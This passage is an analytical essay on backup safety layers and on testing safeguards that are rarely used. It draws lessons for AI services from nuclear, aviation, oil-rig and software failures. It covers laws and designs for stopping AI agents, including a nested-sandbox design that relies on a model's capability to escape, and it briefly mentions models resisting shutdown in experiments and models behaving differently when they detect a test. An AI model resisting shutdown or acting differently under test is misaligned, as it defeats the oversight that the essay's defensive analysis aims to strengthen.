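Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information systems and Vietnam's AI law. The other four mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 because of an export-control order rather than any law of this kind.

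The EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. It does not define a safe state or specify what evidence would justify stopping the system. Under the Act, redundancy "may" be used to make a system robust, and this "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require anything to take over from a stopped system.

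The Act also leaves much of the work of noticing failures to the companies involved. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, while the whole intrusion at Hugging Face took four and a half days.

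Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies hold the power and none has an organisation dedicated to using it. Vietnam's law is clearer. After a serious incident, developers and providers must act, which can include suspending the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

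The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding a model, but none provides for halting one that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but has not passed, would require large developers to maintain the ability to halt a running model. It also lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures for officials to consider.

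A law that did require a working stop would have to specify where the stop applies. Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies may control them, and a stop at one can leave work running at another. Halting the model does not recall a command it has already issued, and none of the six stops can undo a payment or unsend a message. Someone can also restart the agent's program on another server.

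### Stops that need no alarm

Some designs rely less on someone noticing the failure quickly. Perez suggests delaying certain actions before they become final, such as by holding a bank transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. This gives the detector more time to catch a failure, though it does not improve the detector itself. Because the delay also slows legitimate actions, Perez would apply it only to actions that could do serious harm.

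Another proposal is to build processors that stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. Unlike an ordinary shutdown, this works even if nobody sends a command. But somebody still needs a reason to refuse renewal, and an official who routinely approves every request would provide no protection. A late renewal could also stop a healthy service.

Both ideas act from outside the model, which matters because models have sometimes resisted shutdown in experiments. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes the opposite approach, giving a model the primary goal of being shut down. The model would do useful work when it could not achieve that goal.

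In Conitzer's design, the developer would place the model inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that a model with any ability the developer considers dangerous can get out. Just outside it is a simple off switch, and around both is an outer sandbox as strong as the developer can make it. A model that cannot leave the inner sandbox does its assigned work, because that is the best it can achieve. A more capable model gets out, presses the switch and shuts down. Just as the force that breaks the rifle's front lugs also carries the bolt to the safety lug, the capability that defeats the containment also brings the model to the off switch, so no separate detector has to measure that capability.

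Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, but it needs demanding assumptions. Any dangerous ability must also enable the model to open the inner sandbox. Capabilities must grow gradually enough for the developer to test a model that can reach the switch before building one that can do serious harm. The model must pursue the goal it was given and press the switch immediately. After that, developers must stop creating stronger AI.

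Assuming that the model wants to shut down brings back the problem of common causes. If training can fail to make a model refuse harmful requests, it can also fail to make the model want to shut down, so the same flaw could disable both layers, whereas a real lug does not depend on training. Conitzer presents the idea as an addition to other safeguards and considers what would happen if it worked too late. People might depend on a model for years before it found a way to shut itself down.

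The assumption about developers may be the hardest to meet. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, until a model was capable enough to do harm by some other route. OpenAI's decisions in early July 2026 are a partial precedent. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after taking the compromised service offline, although no model had shut itself down and the company had fixed the weaknesses its responders knew about.

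## Testing a part that is almost never used

A fast handover to the standby layer is useless if that layer broke months earlier. On a Gewehr 98, a crack in the safety lug could stay hidden for the life of the rifle, because ordinary firing doesn't test the lug. Operators usually test other standby equipment on a schedule. How much this helps depends on how often they test and which faults the test can find.

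### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose that hidden failures happen at an average rate λ, and that someone tests the part at intervals of T and immediately repairs any fault. The part works just after a test. After a time t, the chance that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. An emergency can come at any moment between two tests, so the chance that the part is already broken is the average of λt over the interval. Since λt rises in a straight line from 0 to λT, that average is

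λT/2

A part that breaks once in ten years has a λ of 0.1 per year. Annual tests leave a 5% chance that the part is broken when someone needs it, and monthly tests leave about 0.4%. If nobody tests it for ten years, λT is no longer small, and the exact calculation gives an average of 37%.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is wrong for batteries that age and for faults that were there from the start. It also assumes that the part stays in service during testing. If each test takes it out of service for a time τ, the part is unavailable for an extra fraction τ/T of the time. With λ = 0.1 per year and four-hour tests, daily testing would take the part out of service for a sixth of the time. The best interval between tests is √(2τ/λ), or about 35 days.

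The most important assumption is that the test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The average chance that the part is broken is then about 5.4%, slightly worse than with an annual test that finds every fault. Weekly testing would lower it only to 5.1%, because nearly all the risk comes from faults the test cannot detect.

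### Diesel generators at nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators supply the power. They have to start at once, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, a plant may operate for decades without needing them in an emergency.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tracks 242 of these generators. It estimates that they fail to start 0.22% of the time and fail to take up their load and run for the first hour 0.33% of the time. About 0.12% break down in each hour after that, so a generator needed for eight hours has about a 1.4% chance of failing. It is also out of service for testing or maintenance 1.5% of the time, so upkeep is about as likely as a fault to make it unavailable. Operators can at least avoid planned work on two generators at once.

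In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, an earlier report from the same laboratory, Ma (2019) writes that tests typically make up over 95% of the starts. Ma counts 126 failures to start among 240 generators in ten years, or one per generator every 19 years. If all those faults had developed while the engines stood idle, annual tests would have left a 2.6% chance of a failed start, about twelve times the estimated rate. The real benefit of frequent testing is probably smaller, because the strain of starting causes some faults.

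Over the last ten years of the laboratory's data, attempts to load and run the generators became more frequent, and a smaller share of those attempts failed in the main group of 234. The formula predicts a change in that direction, though better maintenance could also explain it.

Tests are useful only if they predict what happens in an emergency. To check this, the laboratory compared its estimates, which come mostly from tests, with the generators' record on unplanned demands, and found that the number of real failures was within the expected range. Diesel generators are a fairly easy case, because a test can reproduce most of the emergency by starting the engine, putting a load on it and letting it run.

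### The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves for closing off the well, stood on the seabed. One of the valves, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. An emergency system would close the ram automatically if the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each operate it.

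The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found hidden faults in both pods. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably gave a false signal that the rig had lost power and communications. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery, checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure, until the battery ran down.

In the yellow pod, a valve had two electric coils that should have worked together, but faulty wiring made them oppose each other and would have kept the valve shut. The valve probably opened only because a flat 9-volt battery left one coil without power. In announcing the report, the CSB said the two faults "fortuitously cancelled each other out". Replacing the flat battery would probably have disabled the pod.

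The CSB thinks the ram most likely did close that night. But pressure had bent the drill pipe off centre, and the blades punctured the pipe without cutting all the way through. Oil began to flow again from the well, which the crew had sealed minutes earlier with another valve. If the CSB is right, the hidden faults did not cause the spill, although the backup engaged only by luck.

The CSB concluded that the yellow pod's valve and the blue pod's wiring would both have failed the manufacturer's factory tests. However, US regulations and the industry's recommended practices did not require tests of the emergency system. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* adds that the crew regularly tested the parts needed for daily drilling, but neither the rig's owner nor BP regularly checked the emergency systems for hidden faults.

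Testing after the accident was difficult too. Investigators at first measured the 9-volt battery without connecting anything that drew current, and this type of battery can show a normal voltage when it is nearly flat. Their equipment also powered both coils when they meant to power one, and vice versa, so they concluded that the valve worked normally. The yellow pod completed the emergency sequence in all three trials, though with a delay in the first. The CSB thinks the weak battery died during that trial, which freed the valve to open.

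Even a perfect test of the electronics would have missed the more basic problem that the ram could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe the rig had used for all its drilling until the day of the accident.

### Error-handling code

Much of the code in a large computer system runs only when something else goes wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied how well such code works by randomly sampling 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many machines. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

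In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error it should have survived, then handled it wrongly. In 35%, the fault in the error-handling code was trivial. For example, the code only wrote a line to a log, or it shut down the whole group of machines over an error that could have been minor. In some cases, the code still contained a programmer's note to finish it later. In another 23%, any test that ran the code would have exposed the fault. Simple tests could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

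Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the trivial faults. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, although their developers already used other bug-finding tools. By the time of publication, developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these findings.

The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often error-handling code works. It also leaves out many configuration mistakes, which users tend to report elsewhere, and 21 of the 48 catastrophic cases came from a single program. Still, these were mature, extensively tested systems, and their programmers had often not run the error-handling code.

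### A legal limit on hidden failures

American aviation law now limits this risk. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the design rules for new types of large aircraft, effective 26 September 2024. The old rules allowed the agency to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one more could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers often specified inspections for such failures, but the rules did not require them.

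Designers now have to eliminate each significant hidden failure if that is practical, and otherwise keep the time it can stay hidden as short as possible. They are exempt if the system would meet the safety requirements even with the hidden failure already present. Where two failures could together cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three things:

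- Adding further protection is impractical.
- Once one hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of a catastrophe is "remote", which the rule defines as unlikely to happen to any given aircraft in its lifetime.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The last condition is demanding. By the λT/2 formula, a part that breaks once in ten years would need a test about every seven days to keep its average chance of being broken at 1 in 1,000. A part tested annually could break only about once in 500 years. If the limit applied to the moment just before each test, when the risk is highest, tests would have to be twice as frequent. The rule also makes any necessary inspections a formal limitation on the aircraft, so an airline cannot treat them as optional.

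The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure. Manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, partly because Europe's rule had no such requirement, and the agency kept the limit only for catastrophes caused by two failures. Its guidance also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, and the rule does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Two AI safeguards built on the same model would have trouble meeting that standard.

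An operator of an AI service could use the exemption as a rule of thumb by assuming that any backup it has not tested is broken, then asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some engineers would rather have no such backup. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks in services that run across many machines. Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result. Because a fallback rarely runs, a bug in it can stay hidden for months or years, and by then the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. Testing it properly means recreating the conditions of a real breakdown, which may involve many machines and heavy traffic.

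A fallback may also be worse than the normal method, since otherwise the company would use it all the time, and it takes over just when other things are going wrong. Gabrielson's main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. Amazon had begun to show delivery times on its product pages. To reduce the load on the database that held them, each web server kept temporary copies in a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

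The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, the only effect would have been that customers couldn't see delivery times.

Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to send data to servers before they need it. It also turns some fallbacks into what Gabrielson calls failover, running both methods all the time and choosing randomly between their answers. A fault in either method then shows up in ordinary use. If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson advises using it in the live service as often as possible.

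Testing is not always as hard as Gabrielson suggests, though the 2001 outage is a convincing example of the difficulty. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures in their sample could be reproduced with three or fewer machines, and 77% with a small automated test of one part of the program. Tests like these catch mistakes in a fallback's logic, but they would probably have missed Amazon's problem, which arose when many servers turned to one database at once.

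Constant use also doesn't reveal every fault. On Deepwater Horizon, another valve in the yellow pod had the same wiring fault as the ram's valve. The crew used that other valve in normal drilling, but the daily reports recorded no trouble with it. Constant use also doesn't protect against a mistake shared by a part and its backup, as on Ariane 5.

Some backups, such as the safety lug, cannot be in constant use. A gunsmith could fire a spare bolt with its front lugs cut off, as someone did with a Krag, but that would test the design rather than a particular soldier's bolt, which might have come from an overheated furnace. The best available check on that bolt is probably to measure the steel's hardness. Shutting down an AI service is similar, because an operator cannot do it on every request.

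Amazon's argument applies less strongly to a backup that only stops the system. Gabrielson is trying to keep a service running, and most of the problems he describes come from providing that service in a different way. When a program on a single computer runs out of memory, he is usually content to let it crash. A shutdown mechanism has fewer parts that can fail than a replacement service, although the operator still has to check that the mechanism works.

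### Drills and planted requests

Software has one advantage over steel in testing, because copies of a program are identical. An operator can switch off the first layer in an isolated copy of its service, send in dangerous requests and see whether the backup responds. The copy will not have the live service's traffic, staff or outside connections, so some tests also have to run on the live service. The table lists a suggested test for each of five standby layers, along with faults that each test could still miss.

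| Standby layer | Possible test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on spending | Let a harmless job run over the limit | Costs that the counter does not include |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Cancel a test agent's credentials, then try to use each one | Credentials that nobody listed |
| Shutdown | Stop part of the live service at a quiet hour and look for work that continues | Copies that another team or company runs |
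| Person on call | Raise an unannounced alarm at night | Reluctance to stop a service that customers are using |
| Manual service | Turn the AI off for a day | A sudden failure at the busiest time of year |

Shutdown drills should include a search for anything still running. An earlier drill might have found the model version that OpenAI missed in its July 2026 shutdown, at a time when a delay would have done no harm.

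An operator can test detection by planting a request that it knows to be dangerous and checking whether the alarm goes off, reaches a person and leads to the right response. The request must get past the first layer to test a backup, so the operator may have to place it directly in the records that a monitor reads. This can also reveal whether the monitor is connected at all. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs when METR began testing the company's monitoring.

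Even if a stop procedure works in twelve monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Automated tests can reach that number in an afternoon, but drills that involve people take longer. The nuclear industry gets enough data by pooling records from hundreds of backup generators. AI companies could do the same only if they used similar procedures and shared the results.

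Planted requests cover only dangers that someone has thought of. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the test. Staff who see many drills may start to assume that a real alarm is another drill. OpenAI's staff on call made a related mistake when they traced the June 2026 alert to a test and let the test continue. A live drill also carries some risk, as at Chernobyl, where a safety test led to the accident.

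### Backups that go stale

A safety lug changes very little between shots, while an AI company may update its main model every few weeks. Each update can break a backup that nobody has touched. A new model may use tools that the old shutdown procedure does not cover, or write its requests in a format the monitor misreads. An older model in reserve may be unable to use the current tools or continue a task the new model has begun.

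Faults of this kind come with updates rather than at a steady rate. Suppose the company updates its model every month and each update has a 5% chance of breaking the backup. If the company tests the backup once a year, the average chance that it is broken is about 23%. If the company tests it with each new model before release, that chance is close to zero, as long as the test finds the fault. It is therefore better to test the backup before each release than on a fixed schedule.

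An operator that rents its model from another company may not know when to test. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on British financial firms, warns that a supplier can change a model without notice. The service may keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. Ordinary monitoring would miss this because it only checks whether the service is running. Shelby recommends regularly sending the model test cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors should trigger the fallback. The same test cases would also show whether the fallback still works.

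### Keeping people in practice

Shelby argues mainly that a fallback which exists only on paper "is not a control". This applies especially to people, whom companies often name as the backup for an AI system. They can take over only if there are enough of them, if they still know how to do the work without AI, and if they practise. In one example, a bank's AI assistant answers customers, with a call centre as the backup. While the assistant works well, the bank will be tempted to keep cutting the call centre's staff until those who remain can no longer handle the volume. In another, a company replaces its rule-based system for monitoring payments with an AI model and then dismantles the old system, leaving no fallback.

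These examples are hypothetical, and Shelby is mainly concerned with keeping financial services running rather than stopping an AI system that is doing harm. But there is some evidence that people's skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

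That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. It also did not test whether practice would restore the lost skill. These doctors were still doing colonoscopies regularly, whereas someone whose only task is to take over from an AI system in an emergency would get far less practice. An operator could schedule regular periods of work without AI, but its customers or patients would then go without the AI's help.

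## Looking for harm done by the backup itself

A test can show that a standby layer works, but not that the service is safer with it. During the long periods when nobody needs the layer, it can cause accidents of its own or make people less careful with the first layer. Engineers have documented examples of both, and simple arithmetic shows how much harm a backup can do before it stops being worthwhile.

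### The break-even test

Suppose that a service meets d dangerous demands a year. The first layer fails on a share p of them, and the backup then fails on a share q of those. Without the backup there would be dp accidents a year. The backup prevents dp(1 − q) of them, so it pays only if h, the number of accidents it causes each year, satisfies

h < d × p × (1 − q)

With d = 10, p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, the limit is 0.08 accidents a year, or one every 12.5 years. This assumes all accidents are equally bad. If the backup causes only outages, and each is a hundredth as bad as the harm it prevents, it could cause up to eight a year and still break even.

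The limit shrinks as the first layer improves, so a backup behind a very good first layer has to be almost harmless. If p were 0.001, the limit would be one accident caused by the backup in 125 years.

People may also relax once they know that a backup exists. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.05 as a result, there will be 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 accidents a year, as many as with no backup, even though the backup itself caused none of them. In general, the benefit disappears once p has risen by a factor of 1/q, so a small rise is enough to cancel the benefit of a weak backup.

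Operators would have to run a service for about 37 years without an accident caused by the backup to show with 95% confidence that h is below 0.08. It is more practical for them to look at how backups have caused harm elsewhere and check whether the same could happen in their own service.

### The plate that came loose at Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium, which entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through the core. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, someone pointed out late in the design that fuel from a melted core might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers added metal flow guides to spread out the molten fuel and covered them with six liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

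Lochbaum (2013) adds in *Meltdown Proof* that screws held the liners in place, and that the pressure of the flowing sodium probably tore two liners free. At least one ended up against the underside of the core, where it blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, and both assemblies partly melted on 5 October 1966. *Fermi*, a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports no abnormal release of radiation, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

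The operators had some warning. In June, the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere, and in August the difference was 40 to 47%. They suspected faulty thermometers and moved four assemblies to other positions to check.

Like the safety lug, the liners were a passive backup, so a missed alarm could not disable them. But they could still come loose in the coolant stream, which the reactor needed all the time. Touran (2022) concludes that designers should not put anything in a core that can break off and block it.

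The liners fail the break-even test by a wide margin. Engineers later determined that the accident they were meant to guard against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible. In that case d was zero, so the acceptable rate of harm was also zero. The operators left the liners out when they restarted the reactor. Lochbaum thinks the original design review could have prevented the actual accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose.

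### The shutdown rods at Chernobyl

The backup at Fermi 1 did harm while idle, whereas the one at Chernobyl probably did harm when the operators used it in 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how.

The reactor's rods contained a material that absorbs neutrons, so lowering them into the core slowed the chain reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so it would have reduced the effect of moving the rod. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

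On the night of the accident, the operators had raised nearly all the rods, and the upper and lower halves of the core were reacting almost independently. A shutdown signal could therefore raise the power in the lower half before enough absorber arrived to reduce it. The IAEA's advisers call this "probably a decisive contributory factor". They add that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, since increasing steam in the core was also raising the power.

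Engineers had found the fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had the same type of reactor. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but didn't make them. Apparently, many people thought the conditions needed to trigger the fault would never occur.

The break-even formula assumes that when the backup fails, the accident is no worse than it would have been anyway, so it needs a correction for a backup like this one. If using the backup can itself cause an accident, h grows with every use, including false trips and drills. A shutdown system that people trigger by mistake 20 times a year, and that does serious damage once in 200 uses, causes 0.1 accidents a year from those mistakes alone, which is over the limit of 0.08.

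The rods also had two functions. Operators moved them constantly to adjust the reactor's power, and needed the same rods to be in a good position for an emergency stop. The IAEA criticises this arrangement because ordinary adjustments could leave the emergency system unable to work. The third lug has no everyday function, so it avoids that kind of conflict.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

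Four identical computers flew the Space Shuttle, all running the same software. One programming error could have disabled all four, so NASA put different software on a fifth computer. A different company wrote it, though from the same requirements. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that the backup had to be ready to take over within moments, so it kept itself up to date by listening to the data the main computers fetched from the sensors. If a fetch came at an unexpected time, it stopped listening to that source, so that a fault in the main software could not spread to the backup.

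On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's scheduled first launch, the astronauts switched on the backup and it could not synchronise with the main computers. NASA postponed the launch by two days.

The error was in the main software. When the first computer started up, it calculated a starting time for its regular tasks. About two years earlier, programmers had added a routine that, as a side effect, made the computer read the current time as slightly later than it was. A later change increased that difference, creating a 1-in-67 chance at each start that the calculated time would appear to have passed. The software would then begin nearly all its tasks one cycle late. A few tasks did not depend on that calculation and ran on time, so they appeared to the backup to be one cycle early. The backup treated their fetches as noise and ignored two of the four groups of sensors and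 controls.

The main computers had been running without trouble for almost 30 hours. The backup had detected a real fault, but Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the mission could have gone ahead safely, because the backup would have corrected itself if the crew had switched to it. NASA's engineers did not know this until several days after the launch.

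A two-day delay is minor compared with losing a spacecraft, which the backup was meant to prevent. The added complexity was a more lasting harm. Chevers describes the original backup, which NASA intended only for landing tests, as a simple program of about 12,000 computer words. It grew to almost 100,000 when it had to handle launch and orbit too. The main software also had to change, because it normally ran whichever task was most urgent, while the backup needed everything to happen at fixed times. Programmers made the main software keep to a more regular schedule by converting nearly all its tasks, but the few they left unchanged were the ones that caused trouble for the backup.

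Garman, a NASA software manager, reports that people on the project still disagreed about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall. The main software might have matured better without it, but almost everyone who worked on that software felt more comfortable with the backup there.

### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. This filter is a working layer rather than a backup, but its failure in November 2025 is relevant to any safeguard that every request passes through.

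Cloudflare (2025) explains that the filter relies on a file listing the traits to look for. A database produces a new version every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, so that the filter can keep up with new kinds of bot. On 18 November, engineers changed the database's permissions, partly to improve security, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. When the list passed 200, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

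For a while the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. They restored most traffic in about three hours and everything by 17:06 UTC. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software. The bad file that crashed the newer version and caused an outage left the older one running, but made it give every visitor a score of zero. The resulting false trips turned away large numbers of real people from sites that had chosen to block bots. The software could also have let all traffic through unchecked. Somebody should choose between these outcomes in advance, based on whether an outage or a missing filter would do more harm.

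A filter that blocks everything also gives people a reason to go around it. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for affected companies, including whether staff moved their work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether anyone planned to undo these emergency arrangements afterwards.

Cloudflare plans to check its own files as strictly as files from outside, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. The switches would shorten an outage like this one, but they would need protection from mistakes and misuse.

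### Perrow and Sagan on why backups backfire

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so faults in different parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can understand it and step in. Cloudflare's network had both properties that day. Few people would expect a database permission to affect whether a web page loads, and the file reached every machine within minutes.

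Adding a backup usually makes a system more complex. A service with ten safeguards has 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh safeguard adds ten more. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find out which ones do. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that Perrow made this argument about the Space Shuttle, whose many backups made it hard to predict even for its designers.

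Downer points to a further problem with switched backups. If the part that decides when to switch had its own backup, another part would have to choose between those two, and so on without end. At some point a designer has to rely on a single part that must work.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding them might make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument, which describes three ways extra protection can backfire.

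An added part can disable the others. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose that each engine fails once in 100 flights, far more often than real engines do, and that one working engine is enough to fly. An aircraft with one engine would then crash on 1% of flights, one with two engines on about 0.8%, and one with three on about 1.2%, which is worse than with one. Sagan writes that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. Downer describes a real case from 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines could still provide enough thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls.

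Sagan's second concern is that people who know about a backup may do less themselves. A guard or a reviewer might slacken in this way, though an engine would not. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

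The third is that organisations may use a safety improvement to take more risks. Sagan's example is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, with the second as a backup. The night before the launch, managers at the booster manufacturer wanted to wait for warmer weather, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both rings, and they failed.

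In the break-even test, the decision to launch raised both p and q, which quickly cancels the backup's benefit. If p only doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02, while q rose from 0.2 to 0.5, there would be 0.1 accidents a year, the same as without a backup. Other explanations of Challenger put more weight on pressure to launch, or on an organisation that had gradually accepted warning signs as normal.

Norman adds that conscientious workers will disable a safeguard that stops them from doing their work. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords. At Chernobyl, operators could bypass some of the automatic protection by connecting a wire between two terminals. Uber switched off a working emergency brake because it might interfere with Uber's own software.

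### How strong the effects are

The four accidents above are well known because something went wrong, so they show that backups can do harm but not how often they do. Suppose that 1,000 plants each have a backup that prevents 0.08 accidents a year and causes 0.01. Together, the backups would prevent 80 accidents a year and cause 10. Investigators would trace the 10 to the backups but have no reports of the 80, so anyone who studied only accident reports would conclude that the backups were dangerous. The F-16's ground-collision system is unusual in having a public count of the crashes it prevented.

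Perrow's critics object that his theory is hard to test. There is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to decide that the system must have had too much of both. Some organisations also run complex, dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents. Downer cites Rochlin and colleagues (1987), who studied such organisations and identified redundancy as one of the main reasons for their success. They criticised managers who wanted to remove it for efficiency. But their best-known case, flight operations on aircraft carriers, involves constant practice, which a standby layer in an AI service rarely gets.

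Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, answers Sagan. Bunn accepts that guards affect each other but points out that there is no public data on how much. Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75% effective and assumes that every extra guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, or by 0.95 if the effect is weaker. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

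| Number of guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With six guards, a small change in the assumption moves the result from 0% to 91%. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and the people who run them evidently don't think six are useless. Adding guards could also make each one more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away.

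*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer model to simulate Sagan's three effects. In the simulation, common causes and shirking could make extra guards counterproductive, but riskier behaviour did not. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, not how real guards behave. Bunn suggests gathering evidence of real behaviour from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

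Even in Sagan's example, the second guard helps. The harm comes from adding more after that, which is a reason to examine the fifth safeguard on an AI service more sceptically than the second. Downer notes that critics of redundancy in engineering mostly object to calculations that overstate its benefit, and rarely to redundancy itself.

### The links an AI layer adds

A new safety layer in an AI service can create most of these links, depending on where it sits and what it controls.

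Like Cloudflare's filter, a classifier that checks every request can crash and leave the service either stopped or running without it. A standby layer outside the request path avoids this problem, as long as its own faults cannot activate it. Frequent updates also add risk. A list of forbidden topics that reaches every server in five minutes lets the operator respond quickly to a new attack, but a mistake in the list spreads just as fast. Sending each update to a small part of the service first would slow both the response and the spread of mistakes.

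An emergency control that people also use for daily work may be an equivalent of Chernobyl's rods. Suppose an AI agent and the software that records its actions log in with the same account. Cancelling the account's credentials would stop the agent, but it would also stop the recording that staff need to find out what the agent did. Separate accounts would prevent this with very little effort.

A shutdown mechanism also lets an attacker who gains control of it stop the whole service. Sometimes an attacker may only need to trigger the detector. If a monitor halts an agent whenever the agent reads instructions for making a weapon, anyone who can put such text on a web page can halt the agents that visit the page.

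Switching to a backup can cause trouble even if the switch works. Brooker (2019), a software engineer, warns that designers tend to underestimate the risk redundancy adds by making a system more complex, and asks whether the backup can handle the load once it takes over. A reserve model that normally handles one request in 1,000 may not have the computing power to handle all of them.

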